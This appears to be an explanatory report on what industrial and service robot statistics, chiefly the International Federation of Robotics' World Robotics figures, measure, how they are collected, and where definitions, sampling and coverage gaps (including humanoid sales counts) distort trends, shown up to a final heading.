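# What industrial and service robot statistics reveal about automation trajectories

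## What do robot statistics count, and who collects them?

Robot statistics are yearly counts of the robots that factories, warehouses, hospitals and households buy, and estimates of how many are in use. The most widely used come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a non-profit industry association in Frankfurt that has published annual figures since 1993. Every autumn the IFR publishes two *World Robotics* reports, one on industrial robots and one on service robots. The 2026 edition covers 2025, when factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots, 11% more than the year before, and the number in use rose 9% to 5 million, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

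Robot makers use these numbers to assess their markets. Economists use them to study jobs and productivity, governments use them to compare countries, and people who forecast artificial intelligence use them to judge how fast machines are taking on physical work. The data suit forecasting least, because the IFR counts machines and forecasters usually want to know what the machines can do.

### The basic terms

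The IFR defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, intended for industrial automation. The standard example is the jointed arm that spot-welds car bodies. Müller (2025) explains the terms in this definition in *World Robotics 2025*. "Automatically controlled" means the arm follows a stored program rather than a person with a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means a technician can change its movements without altering the hardware. An axis is one direction of motion, either along a line or around a joint. The definition does not require cameras or learning, so an arm that repeats the same path for ten years qualifies.

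A service robot performs useful tasks for people or equipment. The IFR classes service robots that need a trained operator, such as floor-scrubbing machines in public buildings, as professional, and those that don't, such as robot vacuum cleaners, as consumer robots. Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) explain in *World Robotics 2025*, the companion volume on service robots, that medical robots, such as those used in surgery, have had their own category since the 2024 edition. Wheeled machines that carry goods around factories and warehouses under their own control also count as service robots, even when they work beside a welding line.

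Three measures turn up again and again, and people often confuse them.

*Installations* are the robots newly put into use in a given year. Many suppliers report shipments instead, since they know when a robot left the plant but may not know when it started work. A robot can spend months in transit, in storage, or with a system integrator, a company that builds robots into complete production cells.

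*Operational stock* is the number of industrial robots in use at the end of a year. The IFR estimates it for every country except Japan by assuming that each robot works for twelve years.

*Robot density* is the operational stock per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The IFR uses it to compare countries of different sizes, and it can rank them very differently from the stock. At the end of 2024 China had about 2 million industrial robots, roughly four and a half times as many as Japan in second place. Yet its density was only 166, which ranked 22nd in the world, according to The Robot Report, a trade news site. In the newest figures, from a November release among the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), South Korea ranks first at 1,066, followed by Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469, against a world average of 152.

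### How the IFR produces a figure

The IFR, which robot makers and national robot associations set up in 1987, is a trade body rather than a statistics office. It now represents more than 3,000 organisations, including manufacturers, national associations, universities and start-ups. The leaders presented on its website include a past president from the Japanese maker FANUC, a board member who runs the Chinese maker EFORT, and a committee vice-chair from ABB (IFR, 2026). Müller, who directs the statistical department, says the industrial figures aim to "create information about the robotics industry for the robotics industry".

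*Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022) is the best outside account of the IFR's data, though Jurkat now works in the IFR's statistical department. It points out that academic use has always been a secondary concern for the IFR, which observes car making and electronics, the industries that buy the most robots, in far more detail than others. Economists who want the categories to line up with official industry statistics have to match them themselves.

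Each January, the IFR asks suppliers to fill in spreadsheets with their worldwide installations for the year just ended, and it collects the data until about May. Each supplier reports the same robots in two questionnaires, one sorted by country and application (the robot's job, such as arc welding or stacking pallets) and the other by country and customer industry (such as food or car parts). Both also separate the robots by mechanical type. Suppliers who take part get the results free, and the IFR tells them that the statistics will help in their marketing and in talks with investors and banks.

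The IFR then checks the returns by comparing country totals in the two questionnaires, which should agree for each type of robot, and by comparing suppliers' figures with those from national associations. The associations also supply data for companies that have not reported directly. Japan's association sends consolidated worldwide shipments for Japanese companies, North America's sends shipments by companies there, and China's sends Chinese makers' domestic sales, though it can legally share only its members' figures. Since the same robot can appear in both a supplier's return and an association's, the IFR has to remove duplicates before adding up the figures.

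To protect companies' confidential data, the IFR does not publish any number based on fewer than four reporting companies. If only three suppliers sold metal-casting robots in a country, for example, the IFR would move those robots into an unspecified class and print a zero under metal casting. A zero in the detailed tables can therefore mean that there were few sellers, even if robots were sold. This affects national totals much less than narrow categories.

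The IFR says it reaches nearly all suppliers of industrial robots. Its constitution requires member suppliers to report, and others do so by invitation. Jurkat and colleagues cite an estimate that the data cover more than 90% of the world market. The full reports and the database, with installations and stocks back to 1993, cost €2,500 according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2026* (2026). The free press releases give only the headline figures.

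As an industry body, the IFR has an interest in a growing market, and this shows in the tone of its press releases. Its president said of the 2025 data that automation "is progressing at high speed". But a single company has little reason to inflate its return, because the IFR publishes no company rankings and a false number would have to get past the comparison with the national association. The IFR's self-interest therefore looks like a minor worry for the total of industrial robots sold, and a bigger one for what the IFR chooses to count and put in the headline.

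The IFR counts service robots in a separate, looser survey. In 2025 it invited more than 900 companies to take part and supplemented their answers with desk research. The results published in 2026 are based on data from 238 suppliers, and the IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. It has also begun an annual survey of makers of humanoids, robots with a roughly human form.

Other sources count the same machines in different ways. Statistics offices survey companies about the robots they use, customs offices record the robots that cross borders, and some governments and trade associations publish how many robots their country produces.

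### The picture for 2025

According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the five largest markets accounted for most of the industrial robots installed in factories in 2025, and those markets fared very differently.

| Market | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | more than 600,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
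| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |

China accounted for 59% of the robots installed in 2025 and almost all of the growth since 2024. Factories worldwide installed 542,076 robots in 2024, according to the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). The world total rose by about 60,000, or 11%, in 2025, and China's rose by almost as much. The other countries together installed about the same number in each year, somewhat under 250,000, as gains in the United States, India and Brazil made up for losses in Japan and much of Europe.

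Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, close to a third of the world total. Much of the global figure therefore probably depends on data the Chinese association collects from its members.

The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that sales of professional service robots rose 24% to almost 250,000 units. Nearly half of them, 117,500, move goods. Suppliers also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for housework, and about 7,000 full-size humanoids, which the IFR limits to models taller than 140 cm.

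Adding these numbers together would make no sense, because a robot vacuum cleaner and an arm that lifts car doors would each count as one. Even within industrial robots, as Jurkat and colleagues note, the IFR counts every machine as one unit whatever its size or quality, and many of the robots sold in recent years are smaller and cheaper than older ones. An 11% rise in units may therefore not mean an equal rise in lifting power, money spent, or work done.

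### Adoption and capability

The IFR's main measures all track adoption, which is how many machines people buy and use. They don't measure capability, which is what a machine can do under stated conditions, such as how often an arm can pick an unfamiliar object out of a bin on the first try, or how long it can work before a person has to step in. Adoption and capability are connected, since nobody keeps buying machines that can't do the job, but either can grow faster than the other for years.

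Robot installations can rise or fall without any change in what robots can do. In 2025 they fell 19% in Japan and rose 12% in the United States. Robot makers sell worldwide, so factories in both countries could choose from much the same arms, and the difference was in demand. Brazil is a clearer case, because installations there rose 38% when the car industry tripled its purchases. The IFR thinks investment by Chinese carmakers was the likely reason. A carmaker that opens a plant in Brazil brings in spot-welding robots, a technology that is decades old.

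Adoption of humanoid robots is running ahead of their capability. Companies bought about 7,000 full-size models in 2025, but the IFR describes most current uses as specialised and says they often need teleoperation, meaning a person controls the robot from a distance. The sales figure is therefore not a count of machines doing human work on their own.

Robots' capabilities can also improve faster than companies adopt them, mainly because of cost. Jurkat and colleagues report that the IFR assumes the robot itself makes up only about a third of the price of a working system, with the rest going on computers, software and surrounding equipment. A much more skilful arm may therefore be on sale for a long time before it is profitable to install. In its outlook for 2026 to 2029, the IFR distinguishes advances in AI, machine vision and sensing, which are increasing what robots can do, from easier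 programming and integration, which are lowering the cost of putting them to work. Either would raise installations, so the total cannot be used to tell which was responsible.

New software can improve robots already on the factory floor. If an update let a large share of the existing 5 million arms handle jobs they could not do before, it would greatly increase their capability without adding to installations. Installations might even fall for a while if one arm could now do the work of two.

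Forecasters of AI in the physical world use these figures partly because few other sources have the same reach. Jurkat and colleagues call the IFR database the most important source of quantitative information on robot adoption worldwide, and the best-known economic studies of robots and jobs rely on it. Ito (2025), in *President's Report*, a newsletter column from his time as IFR president, says that governments, the financial sector and investors increasingly rely on the data too, and mentions with pride that Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index* and the United Nations' *Global Innovation Index* cite them. The IFR is almost the default source for a forecaster who wants to extrapolate from a long series with much the same definition across dozens of countries.

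Robot counts also help in judging how quickly AI could change factory work. Software can reach a billion users in a couple of years because copying it costs almost nothing, but each robot has to be built, sold, shipped, wired in and made safe. If AI were about to transform factory work through new machines, those machines would have to appear in the order books of companies that report to the IFR or should report to it. Anyone forecasting tens of millions of new factory robots within three years has to explain how an industry that installed about 600,000 in 2025, and that the IFR expects to install 806,000 in 2029, would get there.

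The check is slow, however. A robot that went into service in January 2025 first appeared in a published total in September 2026, twenty months later. The check also works only for machines that the IFR includes. Neither report includes self-driving cars, probably the most prominent AI-driven machines now operating in the physical world, because the IFR regards them as part of the car industry.

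## Which factory machines do the figures leave out or reclassify?

Many factory machines that pick, load and carry things do much the same work as robots but don't meet the IFR's definition, so it is hard to draw a line between the two. The IFR applies some parts of that definition strictly and others loosely.

### The definition on hard cases

The IFR bases its definition of an industrial robot on *Robots and robotic devices — Vocabulary* (2012), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also known as ISO 8373. The definition requires automatic control, which excludes remotely steered arms such as those that handle radioactive material. It also requires the machine to be reprogrammable, which excludes machines whose movements come from the shape of a metal cam, since changing the movement means changing the part. The term "manipulator" covers the arm's jointed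 or sliding segments but not the gripper or tool on the end, so a factory that fits a much better gripper to an old arm adds nothing to the count. The three-axis minimum excludes simple two-axis units, which ISO 8373 gives as an example of a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

"Multipurpose" is the hardest criterion to apply. Müller takes it to mean that engineers can adapt the machine to a different application, even if they have to alter the hardware, for example by swapping a gripper for a welding gun. Conveyors, lifts and weaving machines clearly do not meet this criterion. Dedicated robots, the IFR's term for robots designed for and controlled by one particular machine, are harder to classify.

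The IFR's robot figures leave out circuit-board assembly machines, which pick up tiny components and place them on a board at high speed. The IFR classes them as dedicated equipment, although they move along several axes and technicians load a new program for each new board. It also leaves out automated warehouse stores, in which computer-controlled cranes run along tall racks to fetch boxes or pallets.

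The IFR counts wafer handlers, the arms that pass silicon wafers from one step of chip-making to the next, because they have their own controllers, even though they seem just as specialised as the machines it leaves out. It counts the arms that move glass panels in display factories for the same reason. If a machine tool is loaded by a separate arm with its own controller, the IFR therefore counts the arm, but it doesn't count a loader that the machine tool controls.

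These exclusions lower the world total in every year and can also distort its trend. The count rises when factories replace built-in loaders with separate arms, even if machines do no more of the work, but it does not change when factories automate further by buying more machine tools with built-in loaders. Readers cannot tell from the IFR's data which shift is larger. The first is probably more common because arms have become cheaper and easier to program, so growth in the count may slightly overstate growth in this kind of automation. Jurkat and colleagues advise readers to treat the figures as a proxy for automation in general.

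Mobile machines bias the trend the other way. The IFR counts wheeled carriers as service robots because they usually have fewer than three axes and cannot manipulate anything. When a maker mounts an arm on a wheeled platform, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. The industrial total therefore understates the growth of factory automation whenever companies automate the movement of goods faster than they install arms.

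The IFR relaxes the last condition, that the robot be meant for industrial automation. A robot bartender, for example, is typically an ordinary industrial arm that mixes drinks, which is not industrial automation. The IFR's committee of robot suppliers nevertheless decided that the industrial figures should include every robot with a typically industrial mechanical structure. The bartender therefore appears in both the industrial and the service statistics, and adding the two totals counts it twice.

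The IFR's categories for industrial robots don't distinguish arms that run on a learned AI model from arms that replay a fixed path.

### What changed in the 2021 standard

ISO's 2012 vocabulary classified robots by intended use. A jointed arm on a production line was an industrial robot, while a similar arm serving food was a service robot. Its definition of service robots excluded industrial automation, so no machine could belong to both groups.

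ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) replaced the 2012 edition. It defines an industrial robot as one for automation "in an industrial environment", so the definition depends on where a robot works as well as what it does. It no longer excludes industrial automation from the definition of a service robot, so a robot on a factory floor can now count as a service robot. It also puts medical robots in a category separate from industrial and service robots, whereas the 2012 edition listed surgical robots as an example of professional service robots. It no longer defines "reprogrammable" or "multipurpose", so the IFR still uses the 2012 definitions of both.

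Müller objects that ISO does not define an industrial environment or say whether it includes workshops and laboratories. The IFR has kept its older approach, which combines a robot's application with its mechanical structure, and he argues that it has worked well. As a result, the IFR counts a surgical robot built around an industrial type of arm as both a medical and an industrial robot, while ISO classifies it only as a medical robot.

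The IFR now lets users undo this choice for data from 2024 onward. Its 2025 edition introduced two application classes, 904 for industrial arms in service work and 905 for those in medical work. Subtracting both classes from the total gives a figure that matches the 2021 standard. This can't be done for earlier years, because those arms are included in a general class for "other" applications. The new classes leave the world total unchanged, but they make "other" applications appear to shrink in 2024. Class 905 also used to mean "others", so anyone who joins old and new downloads by class number will mislabel the older robots in that class as medical.

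ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft of the next edition, may lead to another break in the figures. It sorts mobile robots into industrial, service and medical robots by intended use. It also drops a note from the 2021 edition that classed the arm of a mobile robot as an industrial robot, as the IFR already did. If ISO adopts the draft and the IFR follows it, some wheeled carriers could move from the service report to the industrial one, and industrial installations would jump that year. The IFR departed from ISO in 2021 and could do so again.

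### Robots in the wrong place or year

The IFR accepts shipment data in place of installation data. Its *World Robotics 2017 Industrial Robots* (2017) uses shipments, sales and supply as synonyms and treats any of them as a proxy for robots installed that year. Müller now calls shipment data the second-best option and explains how the error depends on the buyer.

When a factory buys directly from the maker, the shipment is a good guide to installation, because factories seldom stockpile robots or send them abroad. The maker may still not know what the factory uses the robot for.

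Robots bought by system integrators are often counted in the wrong country. If an integrator in Germany builds an arm into a welding cell and installs the cell in Poland, the arm goes into the German figures unless the integrator tells the maker where it went. Some integrators can't do this because they have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, and the maker has little means of checking what the others report.

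Sales through dealers are even harder to record accurately, because a dealer may keep a robot in stock into the next year or sell it abroad, and may not know who will use it or for what.

Counting robots in the wrong country makes countries with many integrators and dealers look more automated than they are, and countries that import finished systems look less automated than they are. These errors distort a country's trend only if the share of robots it re-exports changes, and they cancel out in the world total.

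Timing errors do affect the world total, at least for a year or two. Shipments exceed installations when dealers build up stocks in a boom, and fall short when dealers run those stocks down. Shipment figures therefore tend to exaggerate both upswings and downturns, but the effect should mostly cancel out over a decade.

### Breaks in the national series

Until 2000, Japan's figures included dedicated robots as well as multipurpose ones, while other countries in principle reported only multipurpose robots. Japan's count for the 1990s is therefore too high. Part of any fall between 2000 and 2001 reflects the change of definition, and growth from the 1990s to any later date looks slower than it was. The change also affects the world total, because Japan had far more robots than any other country in the 1990s. Jurkat and colleagues note that dedicated robots already in Japan's stock stayed there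 until they had fully depreciated. The researchers think comparisons between Japan and other countries have been better since at least 2010.

The IFR's series for the United States includes Canada and Mexico through 2010. The IFR began reporting the three countries separately in 2011. According to the IFR, they installed 43,545 robots in 2024, about 22% of them in Canada and Mexico. If that share was similar in 2010, the change removed about a fifth of installations from the US series. Comparisons across the break therefore underestimate US growth, but the world total is unaffected.

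An earlier change in North America had the opposite effect. Through 2003, the figures covered only members of the regional robotics association. In 2004 the IFR switched to data from suppliers worldwide, which brought in more companies, so part of that year's increase came from better coverage. This also raised the world total.

The coverage of Chinese suppliers matters more today. The IFR has received data on their domestic sales from the Chinese association since 2013, the year China became the world's largest robot market. Some of the growth reported for China and the world around then may therefore have come from better counting.

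The association can pass on only its members' figures, so the IFR misses any Chinese maker that neither belongs to the association nor reports to the IFR directly. Reported growth is therefore too low while these makers gain market share, then too high in the year they join, when their whole output is added at once. China accounted for 59% of the world's installations in 2025, so a gap in its figures could change the world total more than a gap in any other country's.

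The association has also reported exports, starting with the 2018 data, but only by country and type of robot. Chinese robots sold abroad can therefore add to another country's total without any record of which industry bought them.

The IFR has made some large corrections. In 1997 it cut Singapore's figures significantly after applying its definition more strictly, and a year later it did the same for South Korea and three other countries after seeing more detailed data. It kept lowering the robot stock for the former Soviet Union for years. As much as 80% of the robots there in 1990 were simple machines that followed a fixed sequence, and the IFR suspected that some had never gone into operation. It stopped counting them in 2007. Forecasters who use data from the 1990s should take them from a recent edition, because early editions include robots that the IFR later removed.

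### Hidden cells and unknown customers

The IFR requires each figure to cover at least four companies, so it sometimes has to move robots up through several classes. If only three companies sold robots to a country's pharmaceutical industry, it would add those robots to unspecified chemical products. If that class still covered too few companies, it would move them to "all other manufacturing", and finally to "unspecified". For small markets, it merges countries instead. For example, it reports Croatia, Serbia, Slovenia and Bosnia-Herzegovina together as the Balkan countries.

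Jurkat and colleagues explain that the IFR applies the rule to installations from 2014 onwards, but not to earlier years. A narrow category can therefore drop from a real number in 2013 to a false zero in 2014. When a fourth supplier enters a market, the hidden figure reappears and looks like sudden growth. The rule does not cover operational stock, so a country's stock can rise in a year when its installations show as zero.

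The IFR calculates its totals for the world, continents and large regions before it hides any data, so the omissions do not affect them. Adding up the published country figures gives a total that is too low.

That also means the disclosure rule cannot explain the gap in the worldwide figures by customer industry. For 14% of the robots installed in 2024, the IFR has no information on the industry that bought them. This gap is shrinking, which creates a problem of its own:

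| Customer industry | Installed in 2023 | Installed in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 125,804 | 128,899 | +3,095 |
| Cars and car parts | 135,461 | 126,088 | −9,373 |
| Metal and machinery | 76,831 | 88,777 | +11,946 |
| Plastics and chemicals | 22,402 | 26,491 | +4,089 |
| Food | 14,685 | 20,792 | +6,107 |
| All other known industries | 74,838 | 77,752 | +2,914 |
| Unknown | 91,281 | 73,277 | −18,004 |
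| Total | 541,302 | 542,076 | +774 |

Installations in known industries rose by 18,778, or about 4%, but the total barely moved because installations in the unknown group fell by nearly as much. The food industry's reported 42% increase over 2023 may therefore reflect suppliers finding out where more of their robots went, rather than more purchases. The same doubt applies to the 16% rise in metal and machinery. The fall in the car industry is more reliable evidence, because better reporting would have raised its figure.

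Unclassified robots make up a much larger share of the figures for earlier years and small countries. Jurkat and colleagues calculated that between 1993 and 2019 an average of 45% of a country's robot stock had no known industry, and 28% had no known application. Even in Western and Northern Europe the averages were 28% and 21%. Both shares have fallen sharply since 2005, which tends to make long-run growth in particular industries look faster than it was. Only eight countries, all European, have industry figures for the whole period, which limits the studies of robots and jobs that rely on them. The world total is also unaffected, since it includes robots whose buyers are unknown.

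### The case for near-complete coverage

Müller says the data cover "almost the whole population" of industrial robots. He argues that the IFR monitors the market continuously and can use national associations' figures to check suppliers' reports and fill gaps in them.

This argument is good for the large, established makers, most of which report directly, but weaker for new ones. A company that neither reports to the IFR nor belongs to an association would be missing from both sources, so comparing them would not reveal the gap. The claim also applies only to robots that fit the definition and that makers sell on the open market. Jurkat and colleagues point out that the IFR does not count robots that a company builds for its own use. The more companies do this, the more the industrial figures will understate growth.

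Jurkat and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 90% coverage. If coverage were exactly 90%, the count of 600,000 robots in 2025 would miss about 67,000, slightly more than the whole increase over 2024. Constant coverage would not affect the growth rate, but an improvement from 90% to 92% in a single year would inflate measured growth by about two percentage points. That is small next to the 11% rise in 2025 but far more than the 0.1% by which installations grew in 2024.

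## How reliable are the figures for service robots and humanoids?

The IFR covers service robots much less completely than industrial ones. According to Müller's volume on service robots, in 2025 the IFR knew of 944 companies that made service or medical robots and had data from 294 of them, so its totals are best treated as a minimum. The figures show roughly which machines sell in large numbers, but they are a poor guide to growth. Counts of humanoids can differ by a factor of nearly three between sources.

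### What the categories contain

The IFR sorts professional service robots by the work they do: farming, cleaning, inspection and maintenance, construction and demolition, transport and logistics, search and rescue or security, and hospitality. Consumer robots do household tasks, keep people company, teach children or help with care at home. Medical robots cover diagnostics, surgery, rehabilitation and laboratory work.

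A feeding arm for disabled people counts as a consumer robot even in a care home, as long as the staff need no special training to use it.

The IFR also requires different levels of autonomy for different classes of robot. In most classes, it counts only machines that can do something on their own, such as navigate. A remotely steered pipe crawler doesn't qualify, and by ISO's definition neither does a factory cart that follows markers on the floor. But in surgery, diagnostics, rehabilitation, home care, and rescue and security work, the IFR also counts machines with little or no autonomy, because the law or the machine's purpose may rule out autonomy. Growth in surgical robots is therefore very weak evidence of what machines can do without a person at the controls.

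Household machines make up almost all of the combined total for industrial and service robots. In 2024 factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots, and suppliers sold some 199,000 professional service robots, 16,700 medical robots and 20.1 million consumer robots. Consumer robots were therefore 96% of the total. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) puts household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers at 97% of the consumer group. Suppliers sold 536 robots for care at home, which need far more skill around people.

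*Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13,275 AI software applications and a total of 20.8 million IFR robots by the work activity each performs, to estimate where AI is useful. It also weights the systems by market value, which helps because a vacuum cleaner costs far less than a welding arm. However, its unit counts mostly describe floor cleaning, and it treats every robot as an AI system, although many industrial arms only replay a fixed path.

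The same sum for 2025 is about 35 million. Nearly all of the apparent increase of 14 million is in consumer robots, and part of that increase comes from a change in which companies supplied data.

### Sales by application

| Type of robot | Sold in 2024 | Change on 2023 | Sold in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professional service robots | more than 199,000 | +9% | almost 250,000 | +24% |
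| Transport and logistics | 102,900 | +14% | 117,500 | +21% |
| Hospitality | more than 42,000 | −11% | – | – |
| Professional cleaning | more than 25,000 | +34% | – | – |
| Farming | almost 19,500 | −6% | – | – |
| Search and rescue, security | 3,128 | +19% | – | – |
| Inspection and maintenance | almost 2,800 | +2,476% | – | – |
| All medical robots | 16,700 | +91% | – | +19% |
| Surgical robots | – | +41% | 8,400 | +57% |
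| Consumer robots | 20.1 million | +11% | 34.2 million | +37% |

A dash means the IFR's free summaries give no figure. Hospitality and cleaning stayed in second and third place in 2025. Most hospitality robots guide visitors, give information or let someone attend an event remotely.

The sales figures and growth rates are inconsistent. If consumer robot sales were 20.1 million in 2024 and grew 37%, they would have reached 27.5 million in 2025, but the IFR reports 34.2 million. Dividing 34.2 million by 1.37 gives about 25 million for 2024, about 5 million more than the IFR published a year earlier. For transport and logistics, the same calculation gives about 97,000 robots in 2024 instead of 102,900.

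The survey design explains most of this. Each year the IFR asks suppliers for their sales in the last two years, so each edition's growth rate rests mainly on companies that supplied both figures. The next year, a different set of companies answers. The sample shrank from 294 suppliers in the 2025 edition to 238 in the 2026 edition, but the figure for consumer robots in 2024 went up. The newer sample therefore probably includes at least one big maker that the older one missed.

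The IFR says that comparing data from different editions is "strongly discouraged". Such a comparison would show consumer robot sales growing 70% in 2025, almost twice the rate the IFR reports.

### What caused the jumps?

The reported number of inspection and maintenance robots grew almost 26-fold in 2024, which the IFR describes as "tremendous growth". That growth rate implies that suppliers had reported only about 109 such robots worldwide in 2023. The increase of roughly 2,700 could have come from a single company.

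The IFR doesn't estimate sales for companies that don't answer its survey, so such estimates can't explain these changes. Reclassification doesn't explain the 91% rise in medical robots either. Medical robots moved to a separate category one edition earlier, and the IFR kept the same classes and code numbers. Reclassification on a smaller scale is possible for inspection robots, because suppliers report their own sales by application. A supplier that sold the same walking robot to power stations and to security firms could move it from one group to another, though the IFR describes no such case.

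A change of sample should distort a comparison between two years less when both figures come from the same edition, provided that companies report both years. If a supplier gave a figure for 2024 and left 2023 blank, all its 2024 sales would look like growth. Outsiders can't check whether this happens, because the IFR keeps company data confidential.

The most likely explanation is that each number is based on very few companies. The 2025 edition had data from 42 makers of medical robots, seven of which had not sold anything yet. The 91% rise came from the other 35, and within it the IFR found increases of 610% for diagnostics and laboratory robots and 106% for rehabilitation and non-invasive therapy robots. One or two companies could cause increases that large by releasing a new product or by answering the survey more fully.

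The following year was very different. Sales of surgical robots rose 57% to 8,400, an increase of about 3,000. If total medical robot sales started from roughly 16,700, a 19% rise is about 3,200 robots, so sales of all the other kinds combined hardly grew. Perhaps demand for those other kinds really did surge and then level off. Surgical robot sales, which grew 41% and then 57%, look more like a trend.

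These jumps also affect the wider totals. Inspection robots accounted for about a sixth of the growth in professional service robot sales in 2024, although they made up little more than 1% of those sales.

The IFR points out that its sample matches the worldwide population of makers well by region, since 44% of all makers are European, compared with 41% in the sample. But these percentages count companies, and a sample with the right share of European companies can still lack the largest European seller. Nobody outside the IFR knows what share of all robots sold came from the 294 companies.

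Despite these problems, the rough ranking of categories by size still holds. Machines that move goods make up about half of professional service robots, followed by hospitality and cleaning. The 24% rise in 2025 probably reflects real growth, since the total is large and transport and logistics rose by a similar amount. A percentage for any smaller group needs a second source.

### Robots that the service figures leave out

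The IFR excludes all military robots because it promotes the peaceful use of robotics. For machines with both military and civilian uses, it counts only civilian sales. It also generally excludes flying drones, except some that are fully autonomous.

The service robot figures exclude self-driving cars for reasons that have little to do with technology. Müller acknowledges that a small delivery robot driving itself along public streets faces challenges much like those of a self-driving car. The delivery robot counts as a service robot, but a machine that carries a person instead of a parcel does not. A forecaster who wants to know how well AI handles the physical world therefore needs other sources for driverless taxis and weapons.

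#### Rented robots

Many suppliers now rent robots out instead of selling them, an arrangement known as robots as a service. The IFR uses the term whenever the supplier still owns the hardware, so it covers ordinary leases too. The IFR counts all such robots available for service as a fleet and reports them separately from sales.

Sales figures cover a single year, while the fleet figure includes robots from earlier years, so adding the two would be a mistake. In 2024 the professional rental fleet grew 31% to more than 24,500 robots. That implies a net gain of about 5,800, which is small compared with 199,000 sales.

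Renting matters more in the United States, where the IFR says it is already the dominant business model. If American warehouses switch from buying robots to renting them, sales fall even though the warehouses are just as automated. Tracking automation there therefore requires data on changes in the rental fleet as well as sales.

#### Amazon's millionth robot

According to IFR's *Survey participation*, suppliers submit eight numbers: robots sold and robots offered as a service, each by application and by type of movement, for two years. A company that makes robots for its own warehouses doesn't sell them or rent them out, so its fleet doesn't fit either measure, and the IFR's published rules don't cover this case.

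Amazon has made its own warehouse robots, mostly wheeled machines that carry goods, since it bought the manufacturer Kiva Systems in 2012. In 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. These machines can't be in the IFR's rental figure, which was only about 24,500 professional robots worldwide a few months earlier.

Amazon's robots are probably not in the sales figures either. A million robots in about thirteen years averages about 77,000 a year. If the IFR counted that many as sales in 2024, Amazon would account for three quarters of the 102,900 transport and logistics robots sold worldwide. That would leave only about 26,000 for the hundreds of other suppliers the IFR lists in this group, which is hard to believe.

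The IFR doesn't count industrial robots that companies build for themselves, so leaving out Amazon's machines would at least be consistent. But the gap is large, since a million robots is equivalent to a fifth of all the industrial robots in the world's factories. The omission also affects the trend, because if a retailer switched from building its robots to buying them, reported sales would rise by tens of thousands without any increase in automation.

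### How many humanoids did companies sell in 2025?

The IFR first recorded humanoid sales in its 2026 edition, according to idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026). The IFR's count of about 7,000 is much lower than most others.

The IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, the form it sends to makers, counts a robot as a humanoid only if it has a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and the ability to move on legs or wheels. Makers report models up to 140 cm tall separately from taller ones. The IFR asks how many robots started productive work at a customer's site, but accepts shipment figures from makers that don't know. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that the 7,000 total excludes consumer and military humanoids.

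Several market research firms also publish totals. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports Omdia's estimate, and Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026) reports IDC's. Counterpoint Research published its own in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), as did Interact Analysis in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026).

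The biggest makers are Chinese and publish figures too. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported Unitree's total. AGIBOT (2026) took the total it announced from Omdia, so the two sources don't confirm each other. *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, published by the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, gives the figure from UBTECH, a Shenzhen company.

| Who counted | Humanoids in 2025 | What the number covers |
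|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | Sales of models above 140 cm for industrial and professional use |
| Omdia, in TechNode | about 13,000 | Shipments, including small and wheeled models |
| Counterpoint Research | about 16,000 | "Installations", including small models |
| IDC, in Tarre | almost 18,000 | Shipments, including small models |
| Interact Analysis | more than 20,000 | Robots produced |
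| Unitree, in CGTN | more than 5,500 | Its own shipments |
| AGIBOT | more than 5,100 | Its own shipments, all sizes |
| UBTECH, in Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission | 1,079 | Its own sales of models above 160 cm, without toys or remote-controlled robots |

Unitree and AgiBot together shipped more than 10,600 humanoids, about 50% more than the IFR counted worldwide. The totals differ because they include robots of different heights.

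#### Size

Small humanoids sell best. According to IDC figures reported by CGTN, AgiBot shipped about 5,200 robots in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size. The rest were half-size or wheeled, judging by the product range described in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Unitree's main product, the G1, is about 130 cm tall, which is below the IFR's height threshold.

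A rough tally suggests that height accounts for most of the gap. AgiBot's 1,300 full-size robots and UBTECH's 1,079 add up to about 2,400. Counterpoint gives Tesla and the Chinese maker Leju about 5% of 16,000 each, or about 800 robots, and their main models are taller than 140 cm. The total is then about 4,000. Unitree's larger models and the many smaller makers would have to account for the other 3,000, which seems plausible.

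"Full-size" has no standard meaning, however. UBTECH says it was the only company to deliver more than 1,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, while IDC credits AgiBot with 1,300. Both could be true, since UBTECH defines the term more strictly.

#### Purpose

The IFR describes the 7,000 humanoids in its count as robots intended for commercial and professional applications "beyond R&D and entertainment". But its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. The buyers were research institutions or companies that use the robots to generate training data for AI. The IFR's description seems to reflect what makers designed the robots for, not how buyers used them.

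The IFR applies its autonomy condition just as loosely. Its criteria require robots to operate without remote control, yet the IFR says that humanoids in use often need teleoperation. If it enforced the condition strictly, the count would presumably be lower than 7,000.

Interact Analysis gives the highest figure in the table for robots built. It estimates that only about 10% of them, or around 2,000, went into real-world applications, which is the lowest figure in the table for robots put to use. The rest went mainly to research, data collection and entertainment.

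#### Orders, production and shipments

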